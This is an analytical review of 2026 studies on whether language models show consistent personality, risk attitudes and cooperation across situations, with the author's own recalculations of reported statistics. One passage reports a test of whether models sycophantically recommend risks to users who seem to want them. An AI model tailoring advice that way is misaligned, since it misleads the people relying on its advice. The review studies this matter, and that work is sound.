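Describing a new situation to a model is easier than creating one. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models a Big Five personality questionnaire before and after telling them they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or going through one of six life events, such as marriage or job loss. It tested four models and two agent systems (software that runs a model through several steps). All the personality scores are self-reported.

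The clearest results are for GPT-4o-mini. After an imagined divorce, its extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. Divorce changed its five personality scores by an average of 1.46 standard deviations and unemployment by 1.34, compared with 0.3 or less for childbirth, marriage, graduation and a new relationship.

The prompt encouraged such changes. It instructed the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and retake the test, included the model's earlier scores, and stated that the place and the event might influence its reactions. A model that follows instructions well should answer as a recently divorced person might. The instructions were the same for every event, so the event itself must explain why divorce changed the scores more than graduation did. But this difference shows that the model can portray a person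 under stress, not that its own tendencies are unstable.

Some of the other figures are unreliable. According to the text, Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14 points after divorce, but a table of standardized effects shows a slight fall. In the same table, Claude's change in conscientiousness is 1.4 times the human figure for all six events, allowing for rounding. The changes in its other traits are also fixed multiples of the human figures, as are GPT-OSS-120b's. Independent measurements would not produce such constant ratios, so the table isn't evidence about either model.

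Situations also made the scores less repeatable. The reliability of a single run fell in all five systems for which Yu and colleagues report it, for example from 0.96 to 0.86 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.67 to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini. They reran any test whose averaged scores had a reliability of 0.8 or less, so the true reliability may be lower.

The software around a model also affected scores. The conscientiousness score of AutoGen, an agent system running on GPT-4o-mini, fell by nearly 20 points in several places, compared with about 2 points for GPT-4o-mini alone. A result for a model may therefore not apply to a product built on it.

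In their study, Yu and colleagues measured performance only with a set of reasoning tests, which GPT-OSS-120b took in different imagined situations. They draw opposite conclusions from these tests, saying both that stressful events tend to improve reasoning and that such events often go with worse results.

### One personality in four conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, changed the purpose of the conversation and scored some real decisions. A persona prompt gave one agent a high or low level of one Big Five trait, and the agent then talked to a neutral partner in four settings:

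- **Ice-breaking:** answering three casual questions.
- **Negotiation:** asking a seller for a refund, while the seller wanted a bad review removed.
- **Group decision:** agreeing on the order in which to save five artworks from a fire, starting from opposite rankings.
- **Empathy:** responding to someone in distress.

Most of the measures concern language. The researchers counted types of words, ran a personality classifier on the text and had an LLM judge rate each speaker's personality. The only behavioral measures were agreement and concessions, which came from the negotiation and the group decision. The researchers didn't use any self-report measures.

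The personalities looked very steady when measured by word counts. Agents told to be agreeable scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four settings, and those told to be disagreeable scored 4.6 or 4.7. The share of conversations that ended in agreement varied much more.

| Trait | Negotiation, high trait | Negotiation, low trait | Group decision, high trait | Group decision, low trait |
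|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Only agreeableness shows a difference in the same direction in both settings. The concessions support this result. Agreeable buyers eventually gave up more than 40 percent of the refund, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10 percent. In the group decision, agreeable agents moved their rankings by about 6 or 7 points out of a possible 12, and disagreeable ones by less than 3.

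For conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism, the difference changed direction between the two settings. These reversals are weak evidence. Every rate is a multiple of 10 percent, which suggests about ten conversations per condition. Each reversal therefore probably depends on a difference of one conversation in one of the settings. The gap between 90 and 30 percent for neuroticism in the group decision is harder to explain by chance, but it doesn't show a reversal by itself.

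Han and colleagues interpret the variation as sensible adaptation, citing a theory that defines a human trait as the average of a person's many changing states. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) describes an older idea that supports this interpretation, the psychologist Gordon Allport's argument that one trait can produce different acts in different situations. For example, agreeableness might appear as reassurance in one conversation and as compromise in another, so a test that required the same act in both would miss the trait.

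But almost any pattern of results can be explained as adaptation after the fact. Real adaptation would be a stable interaction between personality and task, so it should recur when the same agent returns to the same setting, while chance differences should not. A tester could tell them apart by predicting the direction of each difference and then running a second, larger set of conversations. Even successful predictions would only show how personalities assigned by the researchers adapt. Testing whether a model's default tendencies adapt in the same way would require the same design without persona prompts, and with several models to compare.

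## Changing the task: risk-taking

A person who drives fast may keep all their savings in the bank, so a tester has to observe someone in tasks that share little except risk before calling them a risk-taker in general. The same is true of language models. Two studies from 2026 compared models across such tasks. One concluded that most models keep their rank in risk-taking from task to task. The other found that a model's answers to a risk survey predicted how risky its advice was, but its choices between lotteries did not.

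### Separating perceived danger from the decision

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on three tasks. In the navigation task, they flew a drone across a grid of walls while an unseen wind pushed it off course. In the triage task, they watched a simulated patient's vital signs and rated the urgency from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). In the investment task, they divided their money among three assets after seeing the assets' recent prices.

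A model may make a bold decision because it underestimates the danger or because it accepts a danger it has recognized. To tell these apart, Sun and colleagues also asked the models to rate the danger from 0 to 100. If two models both rate a patient's risk at 70, but one assigns urgency level 2 and the other level 4, they differ in how they respond to the same reported danger.

Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5), and fitted a curve to each model's decisions:

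log-odds that the decision falls in category k or lower = θ_k − βx

Here x is the danger rating divided by 100. The thresholds θ_k (k = 1 to 4) set how bold the model is overall, and β sets how strongly its decisions respond to the rating. β was negative for every model in every task, so every model became more cautious as its danger ratings rose. The curve gives an expected decision for each rating, and the average of these decisions over the whole rating scale is the model's risk attitude, a number between 1 and 5.

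They first checked whether the models responded consistently to the same task. Each model faced a low-, medium- and high-danger version of each task 30 times, always in a new conversation. The table shows how much each model's danger ratings varied (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) and how often it made its most common decision when its ratings were similar. Both figures are averages over the three tasks.

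| Model | Variation in danger ratings (%) | Most common decision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2 | 99.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0 | 88.0 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2 | 96.3 |

Some models were less consistent than the averages. Qwen3-Max's ratings varied by 51.6 percent in the navigation task, and Grok 4 made its most common triage decision only 66 percent of the time. The last column also can't show that a model responds to danger, since a model that assigned level 2 to every patient would score 100 percent.

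### Five models in the same order, and a sixth

For the main comparison, each model completed 100 varied trials of each task. Sun and colleagues then ranked the models from most cautious (1) to boldest (6).

| Model | Navigation | Triage | Investment | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
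| Qwen3-Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Sun and colleagues report W = 1.00 (p = 0.017), but only after leaving out Grok 4, which was the boldest model in the navigation task and the most cautious in the other two.

They don't report W for all six models, but anyone can calculate it from their ranks. With n models and m tasks, the formula is

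W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the rank sums and their mean. The mean is 10.5 and S is 97.5, so W = (12 × 97.5) / (9 × 210) = 0.62. The usual chi-square approximation then gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is not statistically significant.

Sun and colleagues give no rule that would have excluded Grok 4 on other grounds. Its decisions were the least consistent of the six models, but they kept Qwen3-Max even though its navigation ratings were more erratic. A model that changes rank is relevant evidence when the question is whether models keep their order.

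Even so, the agreement among the other five models is unlikely to be due to chance. The chi-square approximation is poor for so few models, so the p-value of 0.10 for all six is probably somewhat too high. The exact probability that three random orderings of five models match is 1 / (120 × 120), or 1 in 14,400. If a researcher could drop any one of the six models to get a match, the probability would be at most six times that, or 1 in 2,400. But for the full set, the triage and investment rankings are identical, while the navigation ranking has a rank correlation of only 0.14 with either of them.

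The models ranked differently across tasks in how strongly they responded to danger (β in the formula). Sun and colleagues suggest that β depends partly on the task, for example on what the decision categories mean.

### What else could produce that order

The order of the five models might come from how they use the danger scale. Suppose two models make identical decisions about identical patients, but one rates every patient 20 points higher. At any given rating, that model's patients are healthier than the other's, so it assigns less urgent levels and seems bolder. If it gives higher ratings in all three tasks, it will seem bolder in all three. Such a response bias could therefore produce a stable ranking of risk attitudes among models that all act alike. Comparing the models' decisions in identical situations, without the ratings, would show whether this happened.

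The navigation score may reflect the choice of route more than caution. It compares the number of moves up or down, which count as cautious corrections for the wind, with the number of moves right, toward the goal. But the wind pushes the drone left or right, so moving up or down can't correct for it and mainly helps the drone get around walls. The models also rated the danger only after the flight, when they could see how often they had crashed. A model that flew recklessly would have good reason to call the course dangerous, so its behavior may have influenced its rating.

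These problems make Grok 4's reversal harder to interpret. Grok 4 may take risks in the air but avoid them on the ground, or the navigation task may not measure caution.

The comparison with people also supports less than Sun and colleagues conclude. The 100 participants ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the six models fell in a narrow band near the human average, which Sun and colleagues attribute to alignment training. But a sample of six will usually span a narrower range than a sample of 100, and the study tested no models without that training. It also doesn't report whether the participants ranked in the same order on all three tasks, which would have shown how much consistency to expect.

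### Surveys, lotteries and other people's dilemmas

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, compared three ways of measuring risk-taking in a much larger sample. They started with 54 models from six developers and kept 29. Their two experiments with people ended up with 547 participants.

The surveys are self-reports. The main one, DOSPERT, is a standard 30-item questionnaire on which respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do things such as take a skydiving class or have an affair. The models were prompted to answer according to their own preferences. Grok 4.20 gave the skydiving class a 6 and described itself as drawn to bold experiences. GPT-5.6 Terra gave it a 3, after noting that it has no preferences and can't take classes.

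The lotteries come from experimental economics. A typical question offers a choice between a 50 percent chance of $10 and a guaranteed payment, and the tester raises the payment until the respondent switches to it. The payment at that point is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the respondent values as much as the lottery. This lottery pays $5 on average, so someone who switches at $4 gives up a dollar of expected winnings to avoid the risk.

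The dilemmas are closer to ordinary use. Participants wrote 508 accounts of risky decisions in their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Each model wrote advice on all of them, and an LLM judge compared pairs of replies to decide which was riskier. Fish and colleagues turned these comparisons into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry method, which is also used to rank chess players:

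probability that model i's advice is riskier than model j's = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Grok 4.20 scored 0.53 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored −0.56. Ties aside, the formula implies that Grok's advice would be riskier than Terra's about 75 percent of the time.

A second score measured which advice a model preferred. Each model read a reply from Grok 4.20 and one from GPT-5.6 Terra and rated its preference from −2 (strongly for Terra's) to +2 (strongly for Grok's). Each of the 29 models, including Grok 4.20, preferred Terra's safer advice on average.

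Survey scores predicted both the riskiness of the advice a model gave and the riskiness of the advice it preferred, while lottery scores predicted neither. The published scores of the 29 models give these between-model correlations:

| | Riskiness of advice given | Preference for riskier advice |
|---|---|---|
| DOSPERT survey | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Large lotteries | −0.20 | −0.21 |

With 29 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.39 runs from about 0.03 to 0.66. Different measures of the same type mostly agreed, so the exact survey or set of dilemmas mattered less than the type of measure. Results from the survey and the large lotteries were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.04.

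Fish and colleagues worded each lottery question as a request for advice from someone who had to choose, so the model was an adviser in both the lotteries and the dilemmas. A change of role therefore can't explain why the lotteries failed to predict the model's advice in the dilemmas. The survey predicted that advice better, even though it asked about the model itself.

The link is modest in practical terms. In another analysis, Fish and colleagues calculated the percentage of replies that recommended the riskier option. Each additional point on the survey's seven-point scale was associated with an increase of 5.1 percentage points. The models' survey scores spanned only 1.28 points, so the predicted difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring models is about 6.5 percentage points.

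The same analysis tested for sycophancy. A model might recommend risks to people who seem to want them, so Fish and colleagues included the survey score of the person who wrote the dilemma. Each additional point on that score was associated with an increase of 3.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the model's own score.

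### When a lottery becomes an arithmetic problem

The lotteries that Fish and colleagues gave to people had a top prize of $10. Many models multiplied the prize by its probability and chose whichever option was worth more, so these questions revealed little about how the models choose under uncertainty when they don't calculate the answer.

The scores show how common this was. Each score is the certainty equivalent minus the expected value, divided by the prize and averaged over three lotteries. Fourteen of the 29 models had exactly the same score, −0.017. A model that only maximizes expected value gets this score because the guaranteed payments come in whole dollars:

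- **25 percent chance of $10.** The expected value is $2.50. The model prefers the lottery to $2 but prefers $3 to the lottery, so its switching point is $2.50 and its score is 0.
- **50 percent chance of $10.** The expected value is $5. If the model accepts a guaranteed $5 when the two are tied, it switches between $4 and $5. The midpoint is $4.50, and the score is −0.05.
- **75 percent chance of $10.** The expected value is $7.50, the model switches between $7 and $8, and the score is 0.

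The average is −0.017. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.159 for people. Half the models got the same score, so the test can't predict how those models differ elsewhere.

Raising the prizes to between $1,000 and $1 billion separated the models better. Offered a 1 percent chance of $10 million or a guaranteed $30,000, Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble, which is worth $100,000 on average. Claude Opus 5 recommended the sure payment because the user would probably regret the gamble and couldn't repeat it. Both models scored high on the survey. Fish and colleagues suggest that Claude's survey answers reflect openness to experience, while its lottery answers reflect caution about money. However, they found a similar pattern using only the survey's financial questions.

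The large lotteries produced different answers from different models, but those differences didn't carry over to the dilemmas. Even if a model's choices are orderly, a lottery may not measure anything general. Buchanan and Foster found that when one of their 12 models preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C. Yet adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two.

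A model's willingness to take risks can depend more on the story around a gamble than on its numbers. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five older models choices between a sure gain, a moderate gamble and a large gamble, all with the same expected value. In one scenario, a coach had two minutes left in a championship game. When the score was tied, the models chose the sure half-point advantage 88.8 percent of the time. When the team was 15 points behind, they chose the largest gamble 85.6 percent of the time. In a scenario about changing careers, the pattern reversed, and the models chose more cautiously when the prompt emphasized losses. The effect of emphasizing gains or losses disappeared when Payne gave two of the models only the mathematics, without the stories.

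Payne interprets the results as human-like biases that the models learned from language. But the championship result has a simpler explanation. A tied team that gains a sure half point wins the game, while a team 15 points behind has little to lose by taking a risk. The options have equal expected values in points but different chances of winning, so a sensible coach with no particular taste for risk might make the same choices. Realistic scenarios test behavior closer to what users see, but they also introduce goals that the tester may not have intended to vary.

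### Which models the survey result covers

Fish and colleagues excluded 25 of their 54 models for failing a test of competence or consistency. A model had to correctly answer at least 95 percent of a set of questions about risk and expected value. It also had to give similar answers when the survey was repeated, switch from choosing the lottery to choosing the payment at a reasonably clear point, and give advice of similar riskiness when asked about the same dilemma again. They describe the cutoffs as lenient and acknowledge there is no standard choice.

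These rules are easier to defend than the removal of Grok 4 because they don't depend on whether a model's scores agree across tasks. But removing noisy models tends to strengthen correlations, and the findings apply only to models that pass. Only three of the 15 models from DeepSeek and Moonshot passed, compared with 26 of the 39 from the other four developers. The rules also make the survey less useful as a shortcut. Fish and colleagues present it as a low-effort way to predict a new model's advice, but a tester would still have to collect and judge repeated answers to the dilemmas to find out whether the model qualifies.

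The remaining 29 models also aren't independent of each other, since seven are Claude models and ten come from OpenAI. The Claude models tend to score high on the survey and give bolder advice, while the OpenAI models tend to score low and give more cautious advice. About 80 percent of the variation in survey scores is between developers. Subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores shows whether the survey can also distinguish between models from the same developer.

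| Survey score compared with | All differences between models | Differences within developers |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiness of advice given | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Preference for riskier advice | 0.53 | 0.09 |

These correlations, also calculated from the published scores, weaken the stronger of the two findings. The link with preferred advice almost vanishes among models from the same developer. The link with advice given holds up better, although a correlation of 0.34 is no longer statistically significant in a sample this small. GPT-4.1 is an exception, giving the riskiest advice of all 29 models despite a survey score among the seven lowest.

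A difference between developers can still reflect a real disposition. If Anthropic's training makes its models bolder in both surveys and advice, the survey measures a tendency that carries over from one task to the other. But the evidence for this comes from only six developers, one of which contributed a single model. A user choosing between two models from the same developer also learns much less from the survey than the overall correlations suggest.

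Fish and colleagues tested their prediction on seven newer models. Two failed the consistency or competence tests, and the other five (two versions of GPT-6.1, two Claude 5.5 models and Gemini 4 Argon) fell loosely along the trend line from the original 29. All five come from developers already in the sample, so a guess based on each developer's earlier models might have been as accurate, but the study didn't include that comparison.

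Most of the models can reason before they answer, so Fish and colleagues also reran the tests with less and more reasoning than usual. Survey scores predicted advice better when the models reasoned more. At the lowest reasoning setting, the scores still predicted which advice a model preferred, but they no longer reliably predicted the riskiness of the advice it gave. Fish and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes risk preferences more coherent, but they also cite a study of safety-related tasks that found the opposite. A survey result from one reasoning setting may not apply to the same model at another.

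### Whether response bias could explain the link

Every DOSPERT item asks how likely the respondent is to do something risky, so the survey has no reverse-keyed items that could expose a response bias.

However, a bias toward high numbers probably wouldn't make free-text advice riskier, because the advice contains no rating scale and the judge compares what two models wrote. If survey scores reflected only this bias, they should be unrelated to the advice. The correlation of 0.39 therefore suggests that the survey also measures something else, and adding reverse-keyed items might strengthen the correlation by removing the bias. The other finding is less secure because a model's preference between two replies is itself a rating.

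Some models may be more willing than others to commit themselves, and this broader habit could still affect both the survey and the advice. A model trained to stress that it has no preferences may choose low numbers on the survey, as GPT-5.6 Terra did for skydiving, and may also hedge when a user asks whether to quit a job. The judge would then rate its advice as safer. The model would be behaving consistently, but "noncommittal" would describe it better than "risk averse".

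Fish and colleagues partly addressed this by having a judge label each reply only by which option it recommended, ignoring its tone. The new ranking of models correlated with the original at 0.89, so writing style alone can't explain the scores. But a noncommittal model may well recommend the safer option more often, because keeping a job also commits the user to less than the alternative.

The scores also depend on LLM judges. Three judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96. On individual pairs of replies, the main judge gave exactly the same verdict as the person who wrote the dilemma 66 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent by chance. Errors on individual pairs partly cancel out over hundreds of dilemmas, but a mistake shared by all three judges would not.

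### The same gap in people

Surveys and tasks give different results in people too. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including surveys, tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and questions about how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The table shows the average correlations.

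| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Surveys with other surveys | 0.20 |
| Tasks with other tasks | 0.08 |
| Surveys with tasks | 0.06 |
| Surveys with reported risky activities | 0.13 |
| Tasks with reported risky activities | 0.03 |

Someone who took risks in one task was therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to take them in another. The surveys correlated more strongly with each other, and Frey and colleagues used them to extract a general factor of risk preference that also extended to real-world activities. Among 109 participants who returned after six months, this factor had a retest reliability of 0.85, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*.

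Part of the problem is that people's choices in such tasks are noisy. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from more than 579,000 respondents and estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for surveys and 0.25 for tasks. Even if both measured the same trait, noise would limit their correlation to √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. The correlations found between different types of measures were around 0.1 or lower, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Tasks may also measure skill with numbers. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) found that the relationship between cognitive ability and risk-taking varied widely from one task to another.

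Fish and colleagues call their results "human-like" because surveys outperformed lotteries in both people and models, but the resemblance is only partial. Survey scores predicted which advice both groups preferred, but they predicted the riskiness of the advice written for others only in models. The lotteries also seem to fail for different reasons. People's choices vary from one occasion to the next, while many models repeat the same calculation so reliably that few differences are left to measure.

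Fish and colleagues also say that surveys have "amplified" predictive power in models. Survey scores explained 27.8 percent of the variance in models' preferences for riskier advice (a correlation of 0.53) and 1.7 percent in people's (0.13). But part of this gap could reflect test length, since each person rated replies to two dilemmas and each model rated replies to 508, and longer tests are less noisy. If a person's ratings on any two dilemmas correlate at 0.2, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.33, compared with 0.99 for the average of 508. Giving people the longer test would then raise their correlation from 0.13 to about 0.22, which closes only part of the gap. However, much of the models' 0.53 correlation comes from differences between developers, which have no counterpart among the human participants.

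Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are the only models with scores in both 2026 studies, and which one appears more risk-taking depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious than GPT-5.2 in all three of Sun and colleagues' tasks (navigation, triage and investment) and in Fish and colleagues' large lotteries. But it scored higher for risk-taking on the survey (2.93 to 2.49), gave riskier advice (0.43 to −0.21) and had a weaker preference for safe advice. A tester who had seen only the results of the three tasks would therefore have wrongly expected GPT-5.2 to give the riskier advice. Two models can't establish a general pattern, and the studies may have used different settings. Giving the same large set of models both the three tasks and the dilemmas would show how often such reversals happen.

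## Changing the game: cooperation

A tester can score risk-taking from one model's choices alone, but whether it makes sense to cooperate depends on what someone else does. Researchers therefore study cooperation using games in which each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on the version in the table, which lists your points first and then your partner's.

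| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, yet two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3.

The public goods game creates the same conflict in a group. Each of N players starts with e tokens and contributes some number c to a pool. The pool grows by a factor α, and all players share it equally:

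payoff = (e − c) + α × (total contributions) / N

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven players had 20 tokens each and the multiplier α was 1.6. If all seven contribute everything to one pool, each ends up with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But a player who keeps everything while the other six contribute everything gets 20 + 1.6 × 120 / 7, or about 47.

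A single round of the prisoner's dilemma reveals little about how current models differ. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) found that eight of nine models defected essentially every time. Six of the nine switched to full cooperation when the prompt said that their partner was 100 percent similar to them in its decisions. In their written reasoning, they mostly justified cooperating by their own payoff, since it earns 3 points instead of 1 if the partner makes the same choice. A model can therefore cooperate without giving any weight to its partner's interests.

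Testers can check whether a model cooperates consistently by presenting the same game with a different story, changing the game itself, or having the model play several rounds in a row with the same partner.

### The same game as a different story

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (March 2026), Wang and Zhang gave 82 models from 11 families a voting problem in two wordings, testing each model 20 times per wording. The "survival" wording told the model that it would live if it chose option A, but would die if it chose B and fewer than half of all people chose B. The "majority" wording said that if more than half chose A, those who chose B would die, and if more than half chose B, everyone would live. Models chose B 4.3 percent of the time in the survival wording and 68.8 percent in the majority wording.

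The two wordings describe the same outcomes, except that the majority wording doesn't cover an exact tie. Only the survival wording states that A is safe. Readers of the majority wording have to infer this, and that wording mentions everyone living only in connection with B.

Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, but everyone also lives if everyone chooses A. Choosing B helps only if some other people also choose it. A model with the consistent aim of saving the most lives could reasonably choose A or B, depending on its prediction of what others will choose. The wording may change that prediction.

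The study reports only totals for each family, so it is hard to tell whether the models kept their order. The rank correlation between the families' rates of choosing B in the two wordings, calculated from those totals, is −0.63. DeepSeek's models chose B most often in the survival wording (25 percent) and least often in the majority wording (35 percent), while Mistral's went from 0 to 100 percent. These figures give no sign that the order carried over, but they don't establish a reversal, because six of the 11 families tied at zero in the survival wording and a family's total can hide changes of order among its models.

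The share of B choices rose much less in replies with visible reasoning, from 0.3 to 25.4 percent, than in the other replies, where it rose from 5.4 to 81.1 percent. Differences between models may account for much of that gap.

*Same Game, Different Story*, a July 2026 benchmark paper by Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, compares how often models cooperate in a game told as a business meeting and in the same game told as a conversation between friends. Its robustness score is 1 if a model cooperates equally often in both stories and 0 if it always cooperates in one and never in the other. The paper reports a pooled robustness of 0.783 and a 30.7-point increase in cooperation in the friendly story.

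They derived these figures from cooperation rates read off the charts in a 2024 study of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, without running any models themselves. They then shrank the effects by 30 percent as a precaution. Undoing the shrinkage gives a robustness of about 0.69 and an increase of about 44 points. The table shows the reconstructed rates for two of the four games, before shrinkage. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice if the partner cooperates too.

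| Game and story | GPT-3.5 | LLaMa-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, business | 8.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, friends | 32.3% | 91.3% | 98.7% |
| Stag hunt, business | 16.7% | 56.7% | 81.7% |
| Stag hunt, friends | 33.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The order of the three models reversed completely in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, GPT-3.5 stayed last and the other two were nearly tied in the friendly story. Results from three old models are weak evidence about how models rank, especially since all three rarely cooperated in the business version of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-3.5 got the best robustness score because it cooperated fairly little in either story.

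One could also reasonably object that this isn't inconsistency, since people treat friends and business rivals differently and a model might do so as a matter of policy. Multiplying every payoff by the same number avoids the objection, because it changes neither the story nor the best strategy. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with payoffs from a hundredth to a thousand times the original. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten payoff sizes.

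| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Gemini's lowest cooperation rate is above the highest rates of GPT, Qwen and Claude, so it was more cooperative than those three at every payoff size. Grok had both the lowest and the highest rate of any model, so its rank depended on the payoff size. The average of the five models varied by only 15.4 points, which hides Grok's range of 63.6 points.

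These rates don't describe the models' default behavior, because every prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, at every payoff size.

For each model, the effect of payoff size was also about twice as large in some prompt languages as in others. Part of that difference may come from the wording of the prompts, because the Chinese and Arabic versions described the payoffs as penalties but told the model to maximize its reward.

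### From one game to another, and to teamwork

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games. In the cooperation games, which included the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Trust games, in which a player hands over money hoping to get some back, showed a similar pattern, with GPT-5 Nano again at the bottom and Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. In bargaining games, however, the more cooperative models demanded about as large a share as the less cooperative ones. As with risk-taking, the tendency carried over to some related tasks but not others.

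Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether behavior in games carries over into work. They had 41 open-weight models play six games in two groups of five:

- **Weakest link:** everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort that any player makes.
- **Common pool:** players take tokens from a shared pool that is worth more to the group if they leave it alone.
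- **Common pool with penalties:** players can also pay to punish members of their own group.
- **Collective risk:** the players must together contribute enough to avoid a likely loss.
- **O-Ring:** players draw on a shared budget to improve their own part of a product, and one bad part ruins the whole.
- **Public goods:** players can keep their tokens or put them into a group pool or a global one.

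Each model then staffed teams of agents that analyzed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. An LLM judge scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how many points higher or lower, out of 100, the reports scored when a model's game score was one standard deviation higher. The analysis holds the other game scores, model size and ability benchmark results constant.

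| Behavior in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, weakest link | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Tokens taken, common pool | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 (unclear) |
| Tokens taken, common pool with penalties | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| Contribution, collective risk | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| Withdrawal, O-Ring | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| Contribution to group pool, public goods | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

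Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles "robustly predict" performance and reflect a disposition distinct from general ability, but the table supports a weaker claim. Only O-Ring withdrawal is clearly associated with all three outcomes in the same direction, and models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

The figures for quality in the two common-pool games are also implausible as separate effects, since together they span more than the whole scale. This is probably because the two scores are too similar for the analysis to separate their effects. For a model one standard deviation higher on both scores, the predicted difference in quality is only 13 points.

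The margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the published equation has no term for any further differences between models. The analysis uses 3,473 combinations of a model and a working condition, but each model has only one set of game scores, which leaves 41 models to estimate the effects of six games and five other model characteristics. Fitting the equation to some of the models and predicting the reports of the rest would better test whether games can screen models for teamwork.

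Even the O-Ring result is ambiguous, because withdrawing tokens in that game isn't simply greedy. Each token costs the player something but improves the group's product. If all ten players withdraw 5 tokens, each group's product scores 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 23, below the threshold of 50, so everyone loses. With 6 tokens each, it scores about 54 and everyone wins. Any tokens beyond that are wasted. A model that overspends in the game may also exhaust its team's budget before the report is finished, which would explain why the effect on completeness was the largest. In that case, the tendency that carried over from the game to the work would be better described as wasteful than uncooperative.

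The difference in cooperation between models that reason before answering and models that don't also depends on the game and the models chosen. Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference in the six games. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had found a large one in their public goods game, where players could also join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Four non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, while o1-mini, o1-preview and three settings of o3-mini contributed between 5.4 and 12.6.

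All of those reasoning models were early ones from OpenAI, so they may have cooperated less for reasons other than reasoning. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high setting had only one run. The study's evidence that some reasoning models cooperated less is therefore stronger than its evidence that reasoning was the cause.

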